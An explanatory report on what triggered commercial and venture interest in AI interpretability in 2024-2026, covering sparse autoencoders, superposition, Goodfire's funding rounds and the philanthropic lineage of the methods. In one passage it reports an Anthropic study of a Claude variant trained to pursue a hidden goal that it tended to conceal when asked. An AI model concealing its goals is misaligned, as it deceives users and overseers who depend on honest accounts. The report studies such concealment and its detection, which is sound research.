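# What triggered commercial and venture interest in AI interpretability in 2024 and 2025

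## What counts as a commitment, a trigger and philanthropic seeding

Interpretability researchers examine what happens inside an AI model to learn how it arrives at its outputs. Many took up the work because they worried about the safety of advanced AI. In 2024 and 2025 the field also drew commercial money. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the leading AI companies, ran large interpretability projects on their own models, and investors put $57 million in about eight months into Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools. To explain these decisions, we need to know why each company or investor spent the money when it did, and how much charitable funding had already helped to create something worth paying for.

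### What is inside a language model

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, is a neural network, which uses layers of simple arithmetic to predict what comes next in a text. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good, and nobody writes the rules the model follows. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that developers design the learning procedure but still do not know what the model has learned.

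That is why people call these models black boxes, though the phrase is a little misleading. A developer can read every number in a model but doesn't know what the numbers mean. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that a model performs billions of computations for each word it writes, and none of these computations is labeled.

A network's weights stay fixed once training ends, but its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, change with each input. The activations at any one layer form a long list, which can be treated as a direction in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. A feature is a direction that corresponds to a recognisable concept. Researchers first hoped that each neuron (one entry in the list) would stand for one concept, but *Gemma Scope* (Google DeepMind, 2024) reports that in practice a single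 neuron is active for many unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the idea that a network uses directions almost at right angles to one another, because a space with many dimensions has room for far more of these than it has dimensions. Each neuron would then help represent many concepts.

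To separate the mixture, most of the projects described here used a sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few features. This is a form of dictionary learning, which expresses data as sums of a few elements from a large learned set. Researchers don't specify the features in advance. One feature Google DeepMind found responds to "hot" in "hot cakes" and to "nail" in "hit the nail on the head", and the researchers concluded from such examples that it relates to idioms.

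A person supplies that label afterwards, and it can be wrong. Templeton and colleagues therefore ask for two kinds of evidence: that the concept is reliably present in the text when the feature is active, and that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. Changing a feature while the model runs is called steering. In an example from Anthropic, Claude was about to end a line of rhyming verse on "rabbit". When researchers subtracted the "rabbit" concept from its activations, it ended the line on "habit" instead. Even if the label is well tested, a feature for lying is evidence only that the model has some representation of lying, not that it lies.

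Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network into parts a person can understand. Nearly all the money and computing discussed below went to this branch of interpretability.

### Why not simply ask the model?

A chatbot will explain itself on request for almost no money, so a buyer needs a reason to pay for anything more. One reason is that the chatbot's explanation can be wrong, and Anthropic's best example is how Claude adds 36 and 59. Claude uses parallel paths, one of which estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out the last digit exactly. When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations and learned to do arithmetic separately.

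Researchers disagree about how general the problem is. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs, and that asking a model to explain a decision may change the decision. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, across 18 leading models, a model's explanations often helped to predict its behaviour. They also predicted it better than explanations written by other models, including stronger ones, which suggests some self-knowledge.

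These findings conflict less than they seem to. Carrying the one also gives 95, so Claude's account of its arithmetic predicts its answers very well even though it describes steps Claude did not take. That may be good enough for a company that only wants to know what its model will do with ordinary inputs, but not for anyone worried about concealment. In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers studied a version of Claude trained to pursue a hidden goal. It tended not to reveal the goal when asked, but the researchers found features related to the goal inside the model.

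Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that its interpretability method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that a person needed a few hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words.

### Who pays, and in what currency

Companies that build large AI models mostly contribute staff and computing power, and they rarely publish the cost. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic withheld the size of the model they studied, for reasons of safety and competition. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports the size of its autoencoder and how much text it was trained on. Google DeepMind has disclosed the most. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), the technical report on its first set of tools, reports that building them took more than a fifth of the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's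 2020 model. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) gives storage and parameter counts for the second set.

Venture firms pay cash for shares in young companies, using other people's money, and hope to sell the shares at a large profit. A company usually sells these shares in successive rounds (seed, Series A, Series B and so on), generally for larger sums each time. The firm that leads a round negotiates its terms. Lightspeed Venture Partners led Goodfire's first round, according to Deng (2024), *Goodfire raises $7M seed*. Menlo Ventures led the second, and Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the other buyers, so a lab can also be an investor. B Capital led the third, which raised $150 million. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* gives the valuation, the price the deal implies for the whole company, as $1.25 billion.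 If that figure includes the new money, as such figures usually do, the investors in that round bought about 12 per cent of Goodfire. The company is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, but its shareholders still own shares that they can sell.

Safety philanthropies make grants and expect no financial return. The largest funder of AI safety work in this period was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

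A commitment here is a dated decision by a company or investor to spend money, staff or computing power on interpretability. Most entries in the table below easily meet that definition. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a small commitment, a public demonstration that ran for 24 hours. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Claude* dates the demonstration to 23 May 2024. The dates of Goodfire's two later funding rounds come from Longterm Wiki, a reference site.

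One entry in the table falls short of a commitment but is included because it shows what price a lab was willing to consider. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that Goodfire reportedly turned the purchase down. OpenAI did arrange for outside researchers to examine its models from within the company, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the arrangement, with Goodfire as one of four participants.

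| Date | Who committed | What | Amount or size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2024 | Anthropic | Sparse autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use | About 1, 4 and 34 million features; cost unknown | Templeton and colleagues |
| 23 May 2024 | Anthropic | Golden Gate Claude, a public demonstration of steering | 24 hours online; cost unknown | Anthropic; Timelines Wiki |
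| 6 June 2024 | OpenAI | Sparse autoencoder for GPT-4 | 16 million features, trained on 40 billion tokens (word fragments); cost unknown | Gao and colleagues |
| 31 July 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gemma Scope, free tools for its open Gemma 2 models | Over 400 autoencoders; about 15% of the computing used to train Gemma 2 9B | Google DeepMind |
| 15 August 2024 | Lightspeed and others | Goodfire's seed round | $7 million | Deng |
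| April 2025 | Menlo Ventures, Anthropic and others | Goodfire's Series A | $50 million | Goodfire; Longterm Wiki |
| 19 December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemma Scope 2, free tools for all sizes of Gemma 3 | About 110 petabytes stored; over 1 trillion parameters trained | Google DeepMind |
| February 2026 | B Capital and others | Goodfire's Series B | $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation | Goodfire; Longterm Wiki |
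| Summer 2026 | OpenAI | Explored buying Goodfire; no purchase followed | Over $5 billion considered | The Information; Mowshowitz |
| 16 November 2026 | OpenAI | Goodfire researchers to analyse OpenAI's models from inside the company | Unknown | OpenAI |

The amounts cannot be added together because features, petabytes and dollars have no common unit. The number of features is the size of the dictionary the researchers chose to train, which is only weak evidence of what it cost. The table contains no grants, so if charitable money helped bring these commitments about, most of its effect must have come earlier, through the research and the people the payers drew on.

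### How to trace a trigger

A trigger is the event, result, person or demand that led a payer to commit at that moment. People outside the decision can't observe it directly, and the four kinds of available evidence vary in strength.

Stated reasons are the easiest evidence of a trigger to collect, because companies nearly always give them. Companies write funding announcements for customers, recruits and future investors, while researchers write papers for other researchers, so each group stresses what its readers care about. Goodfire's seed announcement mentions helping developers debug their products and, further down, reducing catastrophic risks. Both reasons may be sincere, but the text alone doesn't show which one moved the investors.

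Timing is harder to misrepresent, and it can rule out some causes because a cause must come before its effect. Golden Gate Claude cannot have prompted the research paper that appeared two days before it. It could have prompted an investment announced that August, but the dates alone can't show that it did. Dates also need care because a decision may be much older than its announcement. Templeton and colleagues write that scaling up sparse autoencoders had been a major priority for their team since a first result eight months earlier. That effort therefore began by the autumn of 2023, and nothing from 2024 can have prompted it.

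A commitment's lineage covers who paid for the earlier work, who trained the people and who built the tools. A commitment is philanthropically seeded if grants or other charitable gifts made it possible in substantial part. Often companies provided this support instead. For example, Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, had founded the mechanistic interpretability team at DeepMind, which paid his salary. Lineage can also be traced back almost indefinitely. Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders to research on sparse coding from the 1990s, long before AI safety had a funding community, and almost any modern technology could be credited to some public research grant. It is therefore sensible to consider only the method, staff and software that a commitment used directly.

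The counterfactual question is whether the commitment would have come without the grants. This question matters most for deciding how much credit a donor deserves, but it has the weakest evidence because nobody can observe 2024 without the grants. Comparisons help somewhat. If firms with no tie to safety-funded research found buyers for explanations of AI, then demand existed without that research. The answer need not be yes or no, since a grant may bring forward by three years a commitment that would have come eventually.

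An invented case shows how these tests can lead to different answers. In 2020 a safety charity gives a doctoral student $100,000 to look for signs of deception inside language models. She publishes a method and releases the code for free. In 2024 a regulator orders insurers to explain every claim that software refuses, and the next year an insurer pays a start-up $3 million to run her code on its claims model. The insurer cites the regulator's order, and the dates fit. Its managers have never heard of the charity and have no interest in deceptive AI, so their motive is commercial, but the method they bought has a philanthropic lineage. The counterfactual is that the order would have made the insurer buy some tool anyway, though perhaps a cruder one if nobody had funded the student. Asking whether the $3 million was "philanthropic or commercial" therefore confuses the insurer's reason for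 paying with theource of the method's original funding.

Real cases are harder to classify, partly because donors and investors are sometimes the same people. When Anthropic raised its first $124 million in 2021, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round and Dustin Moskovitz took part, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Anthropic*. Both men are also major donors to AI safety, and Moskovitz's fortune is the main source of Open Philanthropy's grants. But they bought shares in Anthropic, and a share purchase does not count as philanthropic seeding here because it is not a gift, even where the buyer's reasons were much the same as those behind a grant.

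## How dictionary learning was developed and who paid for it before 2024

Anthropic and a few outside researchers got sparse autoencoders working on language models in 2023. The mathematics behind them is much older and came from neuroscience and research on word meanings. Safety charities paid for a small part of the later work. Anthropic's shareholders, some of whom were also large donors to AI safety, paid for much more.

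### How a sparse autoencoder works

Call the list of activations at one layer x. A sparse autoencoder converts x into another list, c, which gives the strength of each feature and is usually longer than x. It then rebuilds x from c alone, as closely as it can. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used one of the simplest versions. Its encoder, the half that produces c, is a single line:

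c = ReLU(Mx + b)

Here M is a grid of learned numbers with one row for each feature. Each row is a direction, and multiplying it by x measures how far the activations point that way. The encoder then adds a learned constant, b, to each result, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. When b is slightly negative, a feature that overlaps only weakly with x therefore ends up at zero.

The decoder adds up the feature directions, each multiplied by its strength:

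x′ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

The directions f₁, f₂ and so on are the rows of M, and together they make up the dictionary. Training adjusts M and b so as to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible across millions of examples:

L = ‖x − x′‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term, the squared error, is the sum of the squared differences between the numbers in x and their rebuilt versions. The second term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the strengths in c multiplied by α, a number the researchers choose. A larger α leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that this trade-off was smooth, with no point at which the dictionary was clearly right. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide activations into features.

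Cunningham and colleagues also fixed the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise, training could have reduced the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller, without making anything sparser. Each training run was cheap, using at most 50 million lists of activations from a small model and taking less than an hour on one graphics processor.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

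An invented example shows why one would expect this to work. Suppose a model has only two numbers to represent three concepts: Arabic script, DNA sequences and Hebrew script. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart, with Arabic at (1, 0), DNA at (−0.5, 0.87) and Hebrew at (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose also that an autoencoder has learned these directions and that b is zero.

| Concepts in the text | Activations x | Strengths c (Arabic, DNA, Hebrew) | Rebuilt x′ | Squared error |
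|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Arabic and DNA | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

When the text contains only Arabic, the encoder's multiplication gives 1 for Arabic and −0.5 for each of the other two concepts, and ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros. The autoencoder has recovered the right concept exactly, even though all three were stored in only two numbers.

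When Arabic and DNA appear together, the encoder finds the right two concepts but gives each only half its true strength. The strengths (1, 1, 0) would rebuild x perfectly, but no encoder of this simple form can give the right strengths both for every pair and for every concept on its own. When all three concepts appear, their directions cancel, and the activations are the same as for a text that contains none of them. The squared error doesn't measure this loss, because it depends only on x and x′, not on the text.

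Superposition works well only if the concepts rarely appear together. If each of three concepts appears independently in 5 per cent of texts, fewer than 1 text in 100 contains two or more of them. If each appears in half of all texts, half the texts contain two or more, and the model may do better to record two concepts properly and ignore the third.

The L1 penalty matters because the squared error alone often doesn't determine which features are active. The three directions cancel when added in equal amounts, so the strengths (2, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0) both rebuild the activations for Arabic exactly. With α set at 0.1, the penalty is 0.4 for (2, 1, 1) and 0.1 for (1, 0, 0), so training favours the sparse answer. The penalty also tends to make a trained autoencoder understate how active its features are, since reducing the Arabic strength from 1 to 0.95 lowers the total loss from 0.1 to 0.0975.

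Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks learn such arrangements during training. They trained networks to compress lists of made-up features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. In one experiment, the networks had two dimensions for five features of varying importance. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. With five equally important features, each active only 5 per cent of the time, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. For three equally important and equally rare features, the best arrangement is the triangle in the example above.

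Without ReLU, a network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions, because it can't filter out the overlaps. Elhage and colleagues also calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature occupies. When every direction has length 1, this fraction is 1 divided by the sum of the feature's squared overlaps with all the features, including itself. For the triangle, that gives 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two-thirds of a dimension per feature, so the three features exactly fill the two dimensions.

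Networks could even calculate with features in this state. One experiment trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Giving each feature its own two neurons would have limited the network to 20 features, but when the features were rare enough, it handled more than 40. All these results came from toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how far they would apply to real ones.

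### Older work on images and words

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field, then at Cornell University, used a computer to describe small patches of natural photographs as sums of a few elements from a learned set, which is called a sparse code. The elements looked like short edges at various angles, similar to the patterns that some cells in the brain's visual cortex respond to. Their funding can't have come from AI safety donors, who did not yet exist. Elhage and colleagues note that neuroscientists usually treat neurons as the sparse code for what an animal sees, while interpretability researchers treat a language model's neurons as a mixture and look for a sparse code behind them.

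In the 2010s, language researchers began applying the method to word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Directions among these vectors already seemed to carry meaning. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives something close to "queen". Sanjeev Arora and colleagues suggested that the vector for an ambiguous word is a sum of separate vectors for its different senses. This is the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that Elhage and colleagues know of. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues credit several groups with applying dictionary learning to word vectors. One of these groups, Subramanian and colleagues, had used a sparse autoencoder by 2018.

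In 2021 Olshausen, with Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen and Yann LeCun, applied dictionary learning to a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. LeCun was then Facebook's chief AI scientist and is a well-known critic of the idea that AI threatens humanity, so this work did not depend on that worry. Bricken and colleagues describe the resulting dictionary as undercomplete, which means that it had fewer features than the activations had dimensions, so it had no room for the extra features that superposition implies. Still, people outside AI safety had already applied the method to this type of model by 2021. The remaining steps were to use a much larger dictionary and check what it contained.

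### Circuits and Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

The reason for wanting a larger dictionary came from research on image recognition. Chris Olah studied the neurons of image networks at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, and later at OpenAI, where he and his colleagues named their project Circuits. They found some neurons with an obvious function, such as detecting curves, and others that responded to unrelated things. One neuron in Inception v1, an image classifier built at Google, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers guessed that a network could tell such cases apart by using several neurons together, and this guess led to the superposition hypothesis. Circuits identified the problem that sparse autoencoders later addressed, but the method came from other work.

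Olah's employers, Google and OpenAI, paid for this research. OpenAI began as a non-profit and was funded partly by donations. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million over three years and received a board seat. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy and took the seat, later said the seat let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time.

The grant was for general support. Its terms did not tie any of the money to interpretability, and the donor, a safety charity, did not give interpretability as its reason for making the grant. Olah worked at OpenAI during part of the three years, and some of the money may have helped to pay his team. The charity helped to keep OpenAI running while Circuits was under way, but saying that it funded Circuits would overstate its role.

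### Who financed Anthropic in 2021 and 2022

Olah left OpenAI with several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in early 2021. When Anthropic (2021) announced its $124 million Series A that May, it listed Circuits among the team's earlier work and promised to spend the money on AI systems that were "steerable, interpretable, and robust". The investors included Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, James McClave, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a non-profit that later became Polaris Ventures.

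In 2022 Anthropic, which then had about 40 employees, raised a much larger Series B of $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round. The other investors included his close associates Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, as well as McClave, Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. In its announcement, Anthropic cited progress in reverse-engineering small language models, but said it would spend the new money on large-scale infrastructure for experiments on the safety of AI models.

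The two rounds brought in $704 million, and the investors, including the non-profit Center for Emerging Risk Research, received shares in return. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, the administrators of Bankman-Fried's bankrupt companies sold the companies' Anthropic shares to other investors to repay creditors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total that Anthropic had raised by October 2026 at $141 billion. The two rounds made up about 0.5 per cent of that total.

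*Toy Models of Superposition* appeared in September 2022, a few months after the Series B. It lists no outside funder, and nearly all of its 16 authors worked at Anthropic, so the company's shareholders presumably paid for it. The experiments can't have needed much of the $704 million, because the networks were so small that Elhage and colleagues could offer readers an online notebook that reproduces some of the main figures. The main expense was probably the researchers' pay.

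Elhage and colleagues did the work for safety reasons. They wanted to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive people, and they thought a complete list of its features would be a large step towards that. Because of superposition, they couldn't compile this list by examining neurons one at a time. They saw three possible solutions: train models without superposition, use dictionary learning to find the features after training, or combine the two.

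By the time the paper was finished, Tom McGrath at DeepMind, Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing at OpenAI, and Kshitij Sachan, an intern at the non-profit Redwood Research, had repeated some of its experiments. Wu and Mossing reported that this had been "surprisingly easy". OpenAI and DeepMind therefore had staff who had learned about superposition directly from Anthropic nearly two years before either company released autoencoders for its own models.

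### From invented data to a language model

Conjecture, a London company with private investors, took the next step in December 2022. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, by Lee Sharkey (who later joined Goodfire), Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, tested the second of Anthropic's three solutions, dictionary learning after training. Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the researchers built a dataset with known features to check whether an autoencoder could find them. They chose random directions as the true features, twice as many as there were dimensions, and added a few together at a time to make artificial activations. To make the data more realistic, they made some features more common than others and had some tend to appear together.

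They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the artificial activations without giving it the directions. They scored it by matching each true feature with the most similar learned one and averaging the similarities. The autoencoder recovered the true features almost completely, which surprised them somewhat, because it could have rebuilt the activations well using quite different directions. The result depended on α, the strength of the penalty. If the penalty was too weak, the autoencoder could rebuild the activations accurately and still miss the true features, and if it was too strong, hardly any features were active. But a wide range of values worked, and the dictionary could be several times larger than necessary without much harm.

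The results on a small language model were unclear. They looked different enough from those on the invented data that Conjecture called for more experiments. It published early so that others could run them, but did not release its code. Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs Smith wrote their own version, repeated the experiment on invented data, and made their code public. Smith then found seemingly interpretable features in a six-layer language model, including one that detected dollar signs in mathematical typesetting.

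This work grew into the September 2023 paper by Cunningham, Sharkey and colleagues. They studied two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. To judge thousands of features without reading examples of each, they used a procedure that OpenAI researchers had published that year. GPT-4 wrote a description of a feature based on text fragments where the feature was active. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other fragments, and the feature's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

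The results were uneven. Among the first five features in one dictionary, one for the letter W scored 0.55, while one that GPT-4 described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. On average, the features scored well above single neurons and random directions in the early layers, but this advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last. The autoencoder also lost a good deal of information. Replacing one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely next words that would leave it as uncertain) from 25 to 40.

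The researchers also tested the features without relying on descriptions. They gave the model sentences where the natural next word was a name. In one example, Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice gives a snack to someone, so the next word should be "Bob". The researchers then edited the model's activations to make it behave as if the sentence had contained another name. They needed to change fewer features than they did directions from principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. This is better evidence than the scores because it shows that the features affect what the model does.

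The paper's acknowledgements are the first here to name charitable funding for AI safety. They list support for Smith from the Long Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that often supports individual researchers, and a grant from Open Philanthropy to co-author Robert Huben. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, supported Cunningham with money from the charity AI Safety Support. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, provided the processors through the non-profit research group EleutherAI, and OpenAI gave free use of its models for the scoring. The paper names no funder for Sharkey or Aidan Ewart and gives no amounts. The work appeared at a leading machine-learning conference the next year as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024).

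Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October 2023, weeks after Cunningham and colleagues published their paper. The Anthropic team had tried all three solutions from 2022, but gave up on training models without superposition because a neuron could still respond to several concepts even when only one neuron was active at a time. A model can often predict text better by using a neuron for two concepts imperfectly than by using it for one and ignoring the other.

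The researchers chose a sparse autoencoder for dictionary learning over more powerful algorithms, partly because it could handle far more data. They also worried that a more powerful algorithm might extract features that the model itself could not use. A sparse autoencoder is built much like one of the model's own layers, so the model can probably extract the same features. Their version had separate weights for the encoder and the decoder. During training, they periodically reset features that had stopped responding to anything, so that these matched examples the autoencoder was rebuilding badly.

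The language model was very simple, with a single layer containing 512 neurons. The researchers trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of its activations, using dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features, and concentrated on one with 4,096. One of those features responds to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13 per cent of the training text but 81 per cent of the places where the feature was active, and 98 per cent of those where it was strongly active. The neuron closest to it responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so anyone studying the neurons one by one would have missed the feature.

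The researchers also checked whether such clear cases were typical. One of them scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, on a scale where a score above 8 meant fairly easy to interpret. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he couldn't guess what a neuron represented. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the rebuilt version, the model kept 79 per cent of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides. The largest dictionary raised this to 94.5 per cent. Bricken and colleagues warned against reading too much into these percentages, since each further gain may take many more features, and some features may still mix concepts.

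The features may also reflect patterns in the text rather than anything in the model. Bricken and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the model's weights and training an autoencoder on the result. It found many features for single words, but the researchers could make little sense of the others, and they concluded that training had given the real model a richer structure. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later found that standard measures of an autoencoder's quality were broadly similar for random and trained models. The two results are compatible because Bricken and colleagues judged the shuffled model's features by eye, but the later finding means that good scores alone are weak evidence of having understood a model. Tests that change a feature and observe the effect on the output provide stronger evidence, and both 2023 papers included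 some.

Bricken and colleagues describe Anthropic's project and the grant-funded one as parallel, and the final papers came out too close together for one to have prompted the other. Earlier reports did circulate between the groups, and Trenton Bricken, the first author at Anthropic, had commented on Conjecture's. He and his colleagues wrote that Sharkey's team deserved credit for concentrating on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still exploring several approaches. They also took confidence from evidence, largely from Cunningham, Smith and Huben, that the method worked on models with more than one layer, which Anthropic's own paper did not test. That evidence mattered because Anthropic next applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a vastly larger model. But Anthropic already had a working autoencoder, so the grants probably made its decision to scale up a little easier without being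 the reason for it.

By October 2023, Anthropic's shareholders also included Google and the venture firm Spark Capital, so the investors who funded *Towards Monosemanticity* were a more conventional group than the company's investors in 2021.

| Work | Year | Employer | Payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olshausen and Field, sparse coding of images | 1996 | Cornell University | Unknown, but not AI safety donors |
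| Arora, Subramanian and others, sparse coding of word vectors | 2010s | Mostly universities | Unknown |
| Yun, Chen, Olshausen and LeCun, dictionary learning on a transformer | 2021 | Universities and Facebook | Unknown |
| Circuits | To 2020 | Google Brain, then OpenAI | The employers; OpenAI's income included Open Philanthropy's $30 million general grant |
| Elhage and colleagues | 2022 | Anthropic; Harvard | Anthropic's shareholders, including Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried |
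| Conjecture | 2022 | Conjecture | Private investors |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 2023 | EleutherAI, MATS, Bristol AI Safety Centre, Apollo Research | Long Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and AI Safety Support; computing from CoreWeave and model credits from OpenAI |
| Bricken and colleagues | 2023 | Anthropic | Anthropic's shareholders, by then also including Google and Spark Capital |

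## Anthropic, May 2024: Scaling Monosemanticity and Golden Gate Claude

In October 2023 Anthropic's sparse autoencoder worked on a one-layer language model, which was far too simple to sell. Nobody knew whether the method would work on a commercial model, because large models might store concepts differently or the training might cost too much. On 21 May 2024 Templeton and colleagues reported that it worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, the middle-sized model in Anthropic's commercial range. Two days later Anthropic offered the public a version of Claude that brought nearly every conversation round to the Golden Gate Bridge.

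### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

The researchers studied the version of Sonnet that Anthropic had released on 4 March 2024 and was still selling. They recorded its activations halfway through the network, in the residual stream, a running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They expected the middle of the model to contain abstract concepts. The residual stream also has fewer numbers than a layer has neurons, so training took less compute. And because it adds up the output of all the earlier layers, it helps in finding features that a model spreads over several layers.

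The autoencoders worked much like those of 2023. The researchers trained them on text similar to Sonnet's training data, with no images or user-assistant conversations.

The compute needed to train an autoencoder grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so the same amount of compute can train a large dictionary briefly or a small one for longer. The researchers tried many combinations and recorded which gave the lowest loss for each amount of compute. The lowest loss followed a power law, with each tenfold increase in compute multiplying it by roughly the same fraction. The best number of features rose somewhat faster than the best number of steps. The team used these trends, known as scaling laws, to decide how long to train its largest dictionary. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the same approach predicts how well larger language models will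 perform, and that it let the team tune the method with little compute before starting on Sonnet.

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token, or fewer than 1 in 100,000 of the features in the largest dictionary. The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in Sonnet's activations from one token to the next, so up to 35 per cent was missing.

Many features were also dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The number of live features follows from the shares that Templeton and colleagues reported:

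| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live features | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million | 11 |

The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live features. The headline figure of 34 million is nearly three times the number of live features the researchers found. They expected better training methods to reduce the number of dead features. As the last column shows, a larger dictionary often divided one broad feature into several narrower ones. It also contained concepts that the smaller dictionaries lacked, such as a group of features for earthquakes.

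Even the largest dictionary was far from complete. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training text. A dictionary with N live features had a roughly even chance of having a feature for a concept that appeared once in every N words. For a concept that appears once in a billion words, a dictionary would therefore need about a billion live features to have that chance, 85 times as many as the largest one had.

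The computing required would grow faster than the number of features. Templeton and colleagues suggest that the training data would have to grow in proportion to the number of features, because an autoencoder must encounter each concept a certain number of times to learn it. If the features and the training data both increase 85-fold, the computing increases by 85 × 85, or about 7,000 times. They concluded that finding all the features in every layer with current methods would take much more computing than training Sonnet had taken, so Anthropic could examine parts of a commercial model but could not practically examine all of it.

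### How well the labels fit

For the 2023 model, the researchers could check a feature for Arabic script by counting Arabic letters. Abstract concepts can't be checked this way, so they used another model, Claude 3 Opus, to grade how well a feature's label matched the text where the feature was active. A score of 0 meant the label was irrelevant to the text, and 3 meant the feature picked out the concept cleanly. Opus graded about 1,000 pieces of text for each of four features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The labels nearly always fitted when the features were strongly active. The bridge feature also responded to descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder's training data included no pictures.

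A feature's label fitted less well when the feature was only weakly active. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique posted online soon afterwards, objects to naming a feature after its strongest examples, because most of the text that activates the bridge feature has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had acknowledged that weak activity could come from other San Francisco landmarks, and had argued that the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most. That is a fair answer for someone who wants to steer the model, but less reassuring for someone who wants to detect whenever it is dealing with biological weapons. Ignoring weak activity would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss cases where the concept activates the feature only weakly. The researchers had no systematic measure of how often a feature stays inactive when its concept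 is present, which a detector would also need.

They chose the four features for being easy to interpret. For a fairer sample, they compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, and the features were considerably easier to interpret on average. This result calls for some caution because Claude supplied the labels and scores, and automatic scores can be about as high for networks with random weights. For 82 per cent of the features they checked, no neuron in an earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so most were not copies of single neurons.

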